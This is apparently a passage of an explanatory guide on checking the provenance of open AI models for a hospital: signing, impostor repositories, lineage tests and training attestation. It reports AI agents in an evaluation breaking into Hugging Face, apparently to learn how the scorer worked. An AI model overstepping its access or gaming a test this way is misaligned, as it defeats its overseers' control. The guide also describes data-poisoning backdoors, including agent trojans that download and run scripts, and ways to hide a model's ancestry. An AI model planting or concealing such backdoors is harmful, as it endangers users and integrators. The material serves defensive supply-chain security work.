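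Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four Qwen repositories. They reproduced one using only what the model cards disclosed. When they also supplied the fusion setting and the exact format of each tensor, seven matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor. They had to use the volunteer's own calibration data, which the quantiser uses to identify the most important weights. When they recalculated this data for one model from the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched the originals, and 141 of the model's 335 tensors changed. The "0 of 198" result therefore reflects poor records, and most of these files may well be legitimate conversions that someone could reproduce with better information.

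Accepting a rebuild that is only a close match would be risky. Scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among the normal differences between machines, and the statistical test missed one targeted edit. A signature from the volunteer wouldn't remove this risk, because it proves only who released the copy, and a volunteer who had planted a trojan could still sign it validly.

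The hospital's simplest option is to verify the signed original, quantise it on its own machine and sign the result. CoSAI likewise asks for a new signature after every fine-tuning, conversion or quantisation.

### How many publishers sign

The model-signing tools are recent. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable release on 4 April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and the OMS specification followed in June. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

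NVIDIA signs models with its own key just before publishing them. For Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the signed models shown, the signature proves that the files are NVIDIA's release, but the user still relies on NVIDIA to have started from Meta's genuine files. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download the certificate for checking the signature from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both, so the hospital should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it.

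OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment and a prototype using OMS at Kaggle, Google's model hub, rather than a finished integration, although it also lists Kaggle with NGC as a hub that has integrated OMS. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each upload with the uploader's hub account, so publishers need not change how they work.

On Hugging Face, publishers can sign their commits (recorded changes to a repository) with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits on fewer than 2% of the hub's models. The figure is older than OMS and concerns a different method, but nobody appears to have published a newer one. An OMS signature is a file, so publishers can upload one to Hugging Face without special support from the hub.

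Experience with ordinary software suggests that signing stays rare when it is voluntary. The Python Package Index, the main source of Python libraries, dropped support for one type of signature in 2023 because few publishers used it and many signatures could not be verified. By contrast, Maven Central, a hub for Java packages, requires signatures. For now, the hospital will usually find no signature on a model, but this isn't evidence of an attack because most genuine models lack one too.

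### Attacks on names

An impersonator such as Open-OSS, the account behind the fake Privacy Filter, does not need to alter a signed file. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that the repository topped the hub's trending list, so a high ranking is poor evidence of who made a model.

In October 2026 the security firm Pluto Security described a larger campaign, summarised in Russian in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). Seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained only a script and no model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the machines of users who had allowed remote code. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though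 Pluto warns that this is not the number of infected servers. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days, and a copy of the main fake was still online under another account when Antipov wrote.

Hashing alone would not have helped these users, because they had chosen the wrong account and received exactly the files the impostor had uploaded. The hospital should start from the publisher's own website, follow its link to the hub and copy the model's full name, including the account name before the slash.

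Even the correct full name can become unsafe. If a publisher deletes or renames its account, someone else may be able to register the old name and upload a different model under the same address. Any program that still uses that address will then download the new model. Checking the name won't reveal the switch, because the name hasn't changed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew attention to this risk in 2025.

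Stolen credentials have much the same effect. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery in 2023 of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could have used to upload models under the victims' names.

### Pinning a revision and keeping a copy

By default, a program that loads a model from Hugging Face gets the latest version on the repository's main branch, which the publisher, or anyone who has taken over the account, can change at any time. The integrator can instead pin the program to a commit, which is one recorded state of the repository, by requesting that commit's identifier. A program pinned to a commit from before 26 November would have kept loading the harmless template from the Mir2k repositories. If a stranger re-registers a name, a pinned request should fail, because the new repository does not contain the old commit.

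Pinning relies on the hub to return the right files for the identifier. The hospital can avoid relying on the hub by recording the SHA-256 hash of every file when it approves a model and checking each later download against its own list. This works for unsigned models too, but it shows only that the files haven't changed since approval, so a copy that was already trojaned when the hospital approved it will still pass.

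Kliukovkin has proposed building such checks into KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on server clusters. KServe would check each download against a hash set by the operator or a signature from an approved identity. The proposal was still under review, but two of its rules apply to any integrator. If policy requires a signature, the system has to block any model without one, since an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The policy should name the version as well as the signer, because an attacker could otherwise substitute an older, genuinely signed release with flaws that the publisher has since fixed.

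Once it has approved a model, the hospital can copy the files, the signature and the list of hashes to its own storage and let its servers load models only from there. This internal mirror keeps working if the publisher deletes the repository or loses its account name. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. The paper treats this as a gap, because users cannot prove which site a file came from, but it also means that the hospital can still check the signature on its own copy.

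Local copies can also save time. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server that already held a 140 GB model packaged as a container image was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when it downloaded the model again from object storage. The first transfer of the packaged version took about twice as long as a plain download.

### When someone breaks into the hub

These checks matter most when the hub itself is under attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that investigated the agents' behaviour, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. That gives no particular reason to expect altered models, but it is evidence about the purpose of the attack, not a check of the hosted files.

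An integrator can check whether the models it uses match the files the publisher released. If the hospital recorded hashes before July, it can download the same revision again and compare the hashes. If the publisher signed the files with an identity that does not depend on the hub, the hospital can verify the signature even without an earlier copy. If it has neither recorded hashes nor such a signature, the hospital must ask the publisher for the hashes by another route, because a compromised hub could supply hashes that match altered files.

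Signing does not fully protect against a malicious or compromised distributor in the Kaggle design, although CoSAI argues that it completely eliminates the risk of such a distributor altering a model. In this design, the hub itself vouches for the uploader's identity. Someone in full control of the hub could therefore vouch for a false login, obtain a genuine certificate in the publisher's name and sign an altered model, which would pass the hospital's check. The false entry would appear in the public log, but the hospital would be safe only after the publisher had noticed it and raised the alarm. A publisher can avoid this weakness by signing on its own systems, with an identity that someone other than the hub vouches for.

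### A signed trojan

A publisher can sign a trojaned model, knowingly or not. If the trojan came from poisoned training data, an honest publisher will sign the model unknowingly, and every later signature check will succeed. Google (2025), which helped develop model signing, says that signing's guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature alone gives the user no information about what a model does or how it was produced. Signed statements about the training data and process could supply some of that information, but they also depend on the signer's honesty.

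A signature makes the publisher answerable. CoSAI recommends that users decide which identities to trust and withdraw that trust from anyone found to have made a false claim. If a researcher finds the trojan a year later, the hospital can use the recorded hashes to find every server that has the affected files, and the publisher cannot plausibly deny having released them.

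## How can an organisation find out which model a checkpoint was made from?

A valid signature shows who released the hospital's medical model, but not which model the publisher started from. Most publishers fine-tune, merge or compress an existing model, and a trojan in that model can survive the change. The hospital can check which model the publisher says it used. It can also test that claim, because fine-tuning usually preserves much of the original model's behaviour and leaves most of its weights nearly unchanged.

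### What publishers declare

On Hugging Face, a publisher can add a tag that names the base model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) needed pairs of models with a known relationship for *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, and found that the hub has no inherent ground truth about which models were made from which. They trusted the tags most and, where a tag was missing, used model names, descriptions and the similarity of the weights. Among popular models with under a billion parameters, they linked 383 to a parent and found no clear parent for another 148. Some of those 148 may be original work and others may have an undeclared parent, so the count does not show how often publishers fail to declare one.

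Many gaps in the record of a model's origin are probably innocent. The network-equipment company Cisco observes that organisations that fine-tune a downloaded model often keep no clear record of their changes. It also warns that publishers can fake a model's description or remove its metadata, and that often nobody verifies a claim to have trained a model from scratch. Cisco gives no figure for how often this happens. A publisher may hide a model's ancestor to escape the ancestor's licence. An impostor may claim a famous ancestor that the model does not have.

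The publisher's name is a poor guide to which model a checkpoint was made from, even when everyone is honest. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, examined 46 models that NVIDIA publishes under its Nemotron name. According to the public documentation, 27 started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, nine from Meta's Llama and ten from NVIDIA's own. A model can also be several steps removed from its original source. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model that was itself made from Qwen, so a declaration that names only the immediate parent would omit Qwen.

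### Why the ancestor matters

If the hospital knows and trusts the ancestor, it can compare the checkpoint with that reference model and look for changes that the declared fine-tuning does not explain. It also knows what to withdraw if someone later finds a trojan in the ancestor. Cisco says that tracing an incident to its source without lineage records is manual and tedious.

The hospital has to decide what counts as descent before it draws up such a list. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) treat the two as unrelated if the student starts from fresh random weights, because it then inherits none of the teacher's. Cisco's definition of descent includes formal distillation. The wider definition is safer for deciding which models to withdraw, because Chang and colleagues cite work in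 which specially constructed trojans passed from teacher to student. They also caution that descent shows only that a model could have inherited a flaw, not that it did.

### Comparing the models' answers

Nikolić and colleagues designed a black-box test, which needs only the ability to send text to the models and read the replies. The tester prepares T prompts, each an incomplete sentence of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Every model supplies its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). For the suspect model s and any other model m, the agreement rate is the share of prompts on which both give the same token:

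μ(m) = (1/T) · Σⱼ 1[m(xⱼ) = s(xⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is the j-th prompt, and 1[…] equals 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The tester avoids prompts like "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue them the same way.

No fixed agreement rate proves descent. Among the small pre-trained models in the study, two models gave the same token on 33% of prompts on average, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 did so on 64%. The tester therefore needs control models, which do similar work to the candidate parent b but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. For each control cᵢ the tester tries to reject the hypothesis that μ(b) ≤ μ(cᵢ), using a z-test for two proportions. In its standard form this is

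z = (μ(b) − μ(cᵢ)) / √(2q(1 − q)/T)

where q is the average of the two rates. Each z gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.

With many controls, some comparisons could succeed by chance. To allow for this, the Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05/(n − k + 1). The test reports descent only if every p-value is at or below its limit, so the candidate has to beat every control.

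Suppose the hospital's model is said to descend from a certain base model, and the hospital tests this with 1,000 prompts and three controls. The rates in this example are invented. The hospital's model agrees with the claimed parent on 52% of the prompts.

| Control | Agreement with suspect | z | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 8.59 | below 0.0001 | 0.017 | Parent is closer |
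| B | 41% | 4.93 | below 0.0001 | 0.025 | Parent is closer |
| C | 47% | 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.050 | Parent is closer |

The claim passes. If control C had agreed on 49% of the prompts, its p-value would have been 0.09 and the claim would have failed. With the same 49% agreement on 3,000 prompts, the p-value would fall to 0.01 and the claim would pass. Using more prompts makes smaller differences detectable, but a small difference may have a cause other than descent.

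The trade-off also appears in the real results. Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face, without specifying the expected parent. One contained 100 fine-tuned versions of ten models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other contained 383 descendants of 57 smaller models, with less certain labels. They report precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of true descendants that the test finds. On the smaller models, increasing the prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% across the two collections, and recall was 89% on the larger models and 82% on the smaller ones.

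More prompts would not have raised recall much, because the true parent was the closest model in only 93% and 89% of cases. The researchers reached similar accuracy with only 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models disagreed. However, this method loses the formal guarantee because the prompts are no longer an independent random sample.

The hospital's task is often easier because the publisher has named a parent. In that setting, precision was close to 100% and recall stayed the same. However, most of the false claims in this experiment named a randomly chosen model. A false claim that named a close relative of the real parent would probably be harder to catch.

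The choice of controls strongly affects the test's accuracy. With only four random controls, precision on the smaller and more varied models fell below 10%. Two medical models trained independently by different teams may answer alike because they cover the same subject, so the hospital should include other medical models among its controls. It should leave out any that descend from the claimed parent, since their shared ancestry would make them agree with the suspect too and hide a true match.

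When an organisation is withdrawing models descended from a bad one, the main concern is the descendants a test misses. If the hospital group ran 20 affected models, a test with a recall of 82–89% would miss two to four of them. The group should therefore investigate even weak matches, but require a strong match before accepting a claim that a model descends from a reputable one.

### Comparing the weights

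Since the hospital has downloaded the weights, it can also compare them directly with those of a candidate base model, which is called a white-box test. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two separate runs end with nearly uncorrelated weights even if the architecture and data are the same. But fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A measure such as cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones, is often enough to tell whether the checkpoint was fine-tuned from the candidate or trained separately.

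Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool that the company released in April 2026, combines five measures of this kind:

- the angles between token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and parts of words inside the model
- the distribution of those vectors' lengths, which reflects how common each token was in training
- the weights of the normalisation layers, small layers that fine-tuning hardly changes
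- the overall size of the weights in each layer, as a curve through the network
- the weight values themselves, in a sample of corresponding layers.

The kit's score is a weighted average of these measures and ranges from 0 to 1. It leaves out the tokeniser (the part that splits text into tokens) because unrelated models often share one, as StableLM and Pythia do. The hospital can compare two models directly or scan one model against a database, which at its release covered about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. A scan that finds no match does not show that the publisher trained the model from scratch, since the ancestor may not be in the database.

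Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which means the kit missed three relationships and made one false match. It found every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised descendant in the benchmark. Cisco says that all four errors involved extreme restructuring, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialist subject. Restructuring can explain the missed relationships, but it doesn't obviously explain why the kit matched two unrelated models.

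These figures are probably optimistic. Cisco built the tool, chose the 111 pairs and used those same pairs to set the weight of each measure, so the result does not show how well the tool works on models it was not tuned for. The benchmark is also small. Even if the 56 unrelated pairs were a random sample, one false match among them would be compatible with an actual false-match rate of almost 10%.

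A more practical problem is that the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" before loading any weights if the two models' configuration files are similar enough. As Cisco points out in its own announcement, a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained new ones. This shortcut does not wrongly match every pair of independent models with the same design, since the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2. The hospital should still use the score computed from the weights, which the kit reports separately, and disregard any verdict based on the configuration.

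Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and the model-testing company VAIL, applied the kit to 184 models using only this weight score. They listed the 15 closest models to each of the 22 Nemotron models in the catalogue that NVIDIA had built on Qwen weights. Qwen models made up 20.9% of these lists, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. No Qwen models appeared in the lists for the six Nemotron models built on Llama. Traces of the original model therefore remain after NVIDIA's further training, but these group averages do not show how often the kit would identify the right parent for a single model.

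VAIL's method, which compares the models' outputs, ranked the groups in the same order but differed on the models that NVIDIA had trained from its own weights. Their outputs, but not their weights, resembled Qwen's more than the catalogue average would suggest. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, though Chang and colleagues could not rule out differences between the two catalogues. If the training data is the reason, then a shared source of training data can make one model look descended from another when only their outputs are compared.

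### A signature inside each layer

Thakur and Khoury developed a weight test that an uploader cannot evade simply by rearranging the network. A transformer, the design behind most language models, is a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. In the part of the block that the test normally uses, one matrix, W₁, maps the input to a large set of hidden units, and another, W₂, maps the result back to the original size d. The test works in four steps:

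1. Multiply the two matrices in each block to get M = W₂W₁, a square matrix with d rows and columns.
2. Remove the part that trained models have in common. This part is a multiple of the identity matrix I, so the remainder is R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries.
3. Write R as one long list of numbers and scale it to length 1. This list, φ, is the block's signature.
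4. Match the blocks of the two models and average the products of their signatures, (1/n) Σₖ φₖ(A)·φₖ(B), where n is the number of blocks.

Two identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Thakur and Khoury call a model related to the reference model if their score is higher than the reference model's score with any of a set of independently trained models. Step 2 removes a component along the identity matrix that training makes similar even in separate models. Removing this component cut the average similarity between independent small models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

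The main language-model experiment used versions of GPT-2 with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. It compared 21 descendants, three distilled students and 21 pairs of independent models:

| Relationship to the reference model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned for one more pass over the data | 0.980 |
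| Pruned, with 30–70% of the weights set to zero | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 |

The lowest score of any descendant was 0.855, and the highest of any other model was 0.004. Plain cosine similarity also separated the two groups perfectly, so the benchmark was not hard. The distilled students matched their teachers' next token only 1.4 percentage points more often than independent models did, so they were rather weak imitations. Even so, their low scores are expected, because each student started from fresh weights.

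Results on real models were similar. Compared with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same design scored 0.0004 or less. With only seven independent models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 12.5%, so a formal test cannot reach the usual 5% level. The large gap between related and independent models is stronger evidence than the p-value, but it comes from a single model family.

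Unlike the black-box test, this method can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width, so it cannot trace a student or descendant with a different shape. It also gives the same score in both directions, so a high score can mean that A came from B, that B came from A, or that both came from a third model. The hospital needs release dates and documentation to decide which, and the answer affects what it must withdraw. For example, if A and B share a parent and someone planted a trojan in A after they diverged, B did not inherit it.

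### Uploaders who hide or fake an ancestor

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test only on models whose makers were not trying to evade it. An uploader who knew about the test could train the model to choose different next words on prompts of this kind. The researchers leave defences against this to future work.

Thakur and Khoury tested some disguises an uploader could use. One is to shuffle the hidden units inside each block, which doesn't change what the model does. When they did this to fine-tuned versions of four well-known models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plain cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal. Their own score stayed the same because it uses the product W₂W₁, in which the shuffling cancels out.

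Another attack searches for small weight changes that lower the score without damaging the model. On a small network that was not a language model, it lowered the score to the level of an unrelated model while increasing the error measure by only 1.5%. Reliably pushing the score below that level increased the error measure by 12%. An increase of 1.5% would not deter many attackers, though the figure may differ for a large language model.

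An uploader can also disguise a model by rotating the vectors that pass between blocks and adjusting the weights to match, which destroys the score. Thakur and Khoury argue that this would change the output of models such as Llama, because these models' normalisation layers multiply each dimension by a learned factor. That protection looks weak, since an uploader can move those factors into the matrices that follow, set the factors to one, and then rotate without changing the output. Two of Cisco's measures should still work, because rotation doesn't change the lengths of the embeddings or the angles between them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is original if its publisher had a reason to hide its origin.

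Faking a checkpoint's ancestry is harder if the hospital checks the weights. Anyone can write a false tag, and copying a famous model's configuration might be enough to pass the kit's shortcut check. Training on a famous model's answers could raise the agreement rate in a black-box test. But to get a high score from the weights, someone would in practice have to start from the famous model's own weights, which would make the claim of descent true.

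### What a proven ancestor leaves open

An attacker can make a trojaned model pass these tests by starting from a good one. Merging a trojaned adapter like AISLE's into the weights changes them only slightly. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, merging harmless adapters left a score of 0.998, and the calculation would not distinguish them from a malicious adapter of similar size. Lineage tests are meant to give the same result despite small changes, so they can miss a trojan that changes the weights only slightly.

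If the publisher says the hospital's model is based on Llama, the hospital should get that base model from Meta's own repository, check its files and compare the two models' weights. If the weights match poorly, the hospital should ask the publisher for an explanation before using the model. A good match confirms where the model started and gives the hospital a reference model for closer inspection. Only the publisher's training records could show what it added afterwards and from which data.

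## What can a supplier show about how a model was trained?

The hospital now knows where its medical model started. To learn what the publisher added, and from which data, it has to ask the publisher for records, which can range from a page of text to a mathematical proof. Publishers of large language models rarely offer more than the weakest kinds because the stronger ones are expensive or don't yet work at that scale.

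### Descriptions the publisher writes

A model card is the page that describes a model on a hub. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document listing the model's intended uses, test results and some information about its training data. Almost every well-known open model has one. Anyone can read it for free, but whoever controls the account can write anything in it, as the fake Privacy Filter showed.

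An AI bill of materials gives similar information in a list that software can read, covering the base model, datasets, code libraries and licences. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) objects that they record lineage without cryptographic verification. A publisher can in fact sign a CycloneDX list, but the signature shows only who wrote it, and a publisher who wants to hide a dataset can leave it out. The list is most useful after an incident. If someone finds poisoned data in a public dataset, the hospital group can search the lists for all 20 of its models at once, provided that the publishers supplied them and filled them in honestly.

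### Signed records of a training run

CoSAI recommends that publishers put such information into attestations, which are signed statements that tie each claim to a named party. A claim about origin has the form "process P produced model X from inputs I, according to A". A claim about a property might give the model's benchmark score. The hospital's software could then reject any model whose attested inputs included an untrusted dataset.

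Ordinary software already has standards for this. in-toto is a format for attestations, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a record of a program's build should contain. For the hospital's model, the record would link the hash of the finished files to the training system's identity, the code version, the settings, and the hashes of the base model and datasets.

SLSA's levels mainly concern who could falsify the record. At level 1 a record exists, but the publisher could have written it by hand. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps the signing key away from the people whose builds it runs, so a dishonest engineer cannot forge a record, though the service's operator still can. For a small Python library built on GitHub's machines, the operator is an outsider with no obvious reason to lie. The developer of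 a large language model usually controls the software on its own training cluster, so it would be vouching for itself.

Checking such a record is easy once the hospital has hashed the files. Producing one is harder, because a training run can last for weeks, restart after failures and use a different mixture of data towards the end. In September 2025, CoSAI still described signed origin records as a goal for future releases of OpenSSF's signing library. No leading open-weight language model appears to come with a signed record of its whole training.

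Sharif proposes one possible version of a complete chain in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that writes internet standards. The draft expired in October 2026. In it, the publisher hashes every training document, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree like the one Sigstore's log uses, and signs the root. The signed statement about the weights then includes the hash of the statement about the data. Further statements cover any quantised copy, the running system and each answer it gives. The tree would let the publisher prove that one document was in the training data without revealing the rest. Meiklejohn and colleagues also suggest that publishers use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets.

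A proof that a document was present is of little use against trojans, because the hospital wants to know that poisoned documents were absent and does not know what they would look like. Sharif's format includes a field for the results of poison screening. In the example, it records zero flagged documents, but this shows only that the publisher's own filter found nothing. A signed root also does not prove that the training run used the data it covers, since a dishonest publisher could sign the root of a clean collection and train on another.

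### Evidence that depends less on the publisher's word

Special hardware could close that last gap. Some processors run programs in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in. If a training program ran there and hashed its incoming data and finished weights, the chip could sign those hashes along with the program's. The hospital would then trust the chip maker instead of the publisher. Someone would still have to read the training program, because the chip would also sign the hash of a malicious one.

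Checking the signature takes almost no time, but a supplier who trains on its own servers has physical access to them and may be able to extract the signing keys. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, reports an attack that extracted such keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under 1,000 dollars. NVIDIA sells graphics processors with a protected mode, but companies use it mainly to keep data private while a model runs. No major language model is publicly documented as having come from a fully attested training run.

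Another approach is to repeat parts of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. A checker picks some intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and accepts the result if it is within a set distance of the weights saved at the end. The tolerance is necessary because different machines round differently. Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, described ways to fool the check in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023).

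Spot checks are also poorly suited to catching trojans. If the publisher cheated in k training intervals and the checker repeats a randomly chosen share q of all intervals, the probability of missing every bad one is (1 − q)ᵏ. A few hundred poisoned documents could fit into a single interval, and a checker who repeats 5% of the intervals has a 95% chance of missing it.

A trainer can produce a short cryptographic proof, covering every training step, that the weights came from a particular dataset by a particular procedure, without revealing the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). For an image model with 10 million parameters, checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the hospital's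 language model probably has hundreds of times as many parameters. Nobody appears to use the method for large language models.

### What outsiders can check in a fully open release

Most models described as open come with weights but no training data. A few projects publish nearly everything. EleutherAI's Pythia models, for example, come with the code, the data, intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training algorithm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used these to resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, following the original procedure exactly. An outsider could do the same to check that a stretch of training leads to the published weights. Anyone can also search the data for a suspicious phrase or web address.

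Meta reports that training its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took 1.46 million hours of processor time. At two dollars an hour, repeating the entire run would cost about 3 million dollars. It would also require the training data, which is not public, and small differences in rounding could still lead to different weights.

Published training data can still be poisoned. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses GAPERON, a family of open models whose makers planted language-switching trojans during the original pre-training. The makers intended the trojans for safety research and disclosed them. Without that disclosure, a user would have needed to find the relevant examples in an enormous collection. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text at the moment it is copied into a dataset, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma,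 a public dataset made for the open OLMo models. They also cite an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data, so a search for it would find nothing.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%, which for a large model means a huge number of documents. Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations,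 72 in total.

A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. Then came the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The target behaviour was gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

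Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it, and n is the number of tokens. They compared 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the trojan as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

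The same pattern appeared when the target behaviour was a switch from English to German, and when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

The main result concerns a trojan that makes the model produce gibberish, which is harmless and obvious once triggered. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether the trojan would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan. The models were also trained on far less text for their size than many current ones. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter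 Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee one poisoned page could make that page longer.

In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data and three standard kinds of post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The trojan was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which the user's own request would supply. The other was a rare string of punctuation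 that the attacker would have to place in text the agent reads.

| Model size | Success with the company name in a path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the risk on a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the command on one set of ordinary shell tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the other control prompts. They scored as well as clean models on benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size after pre-training.

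The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary-looking texts, such as a note about a software change, that mentioned the trigger and the command as a routine fact and contained no sample conversations. They reached 92.7% with the company name, while documents that imitated a chat reached 3.2%. A filter that looks for text resembling an agent's conversation would therefore miss the more effective attack.

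The experiment shows that a trojan from poisoned web text can survive clean post-training, which Souly and colleagues had left open. It does not show that 250 documents can produce this trojan. A poisoned share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the rate was lower, at 0.8%, in a run with about twenty times as many poisoned documents, so neither figure is precise.

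### An honest supplier with perfect records

Suppose the publisher of the hospital's base model collects web text that contains such documents. It hashes every document, signs the list, trains on attested hardware and proves each step correct. Every statement it makes is true and every check succeeds, but the model still has a trojan. The trojan came from the data, and the proofs show only that the stated procedure turned the stated data into these weights.

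Filtering would have to be extremely good to prevent this. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work. If an attacker got 10,000 into the collected text, the publisher's filter would have to remove 99% of them to get down to that number. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web pages. But because nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to monitor an agent's commands before they run.

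### Judging the supplier

Records cannot prove how a model was trained, so an integrator also has to judge the company or person behind them. The hospital can ask whether it knows the publisher's legal identity, whether the publisher explains where its data came from, how the publisher has handled earlier security reports, and who might be able to pressure it. Many buyers instead ask only which country the model comes from. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models are widely used.

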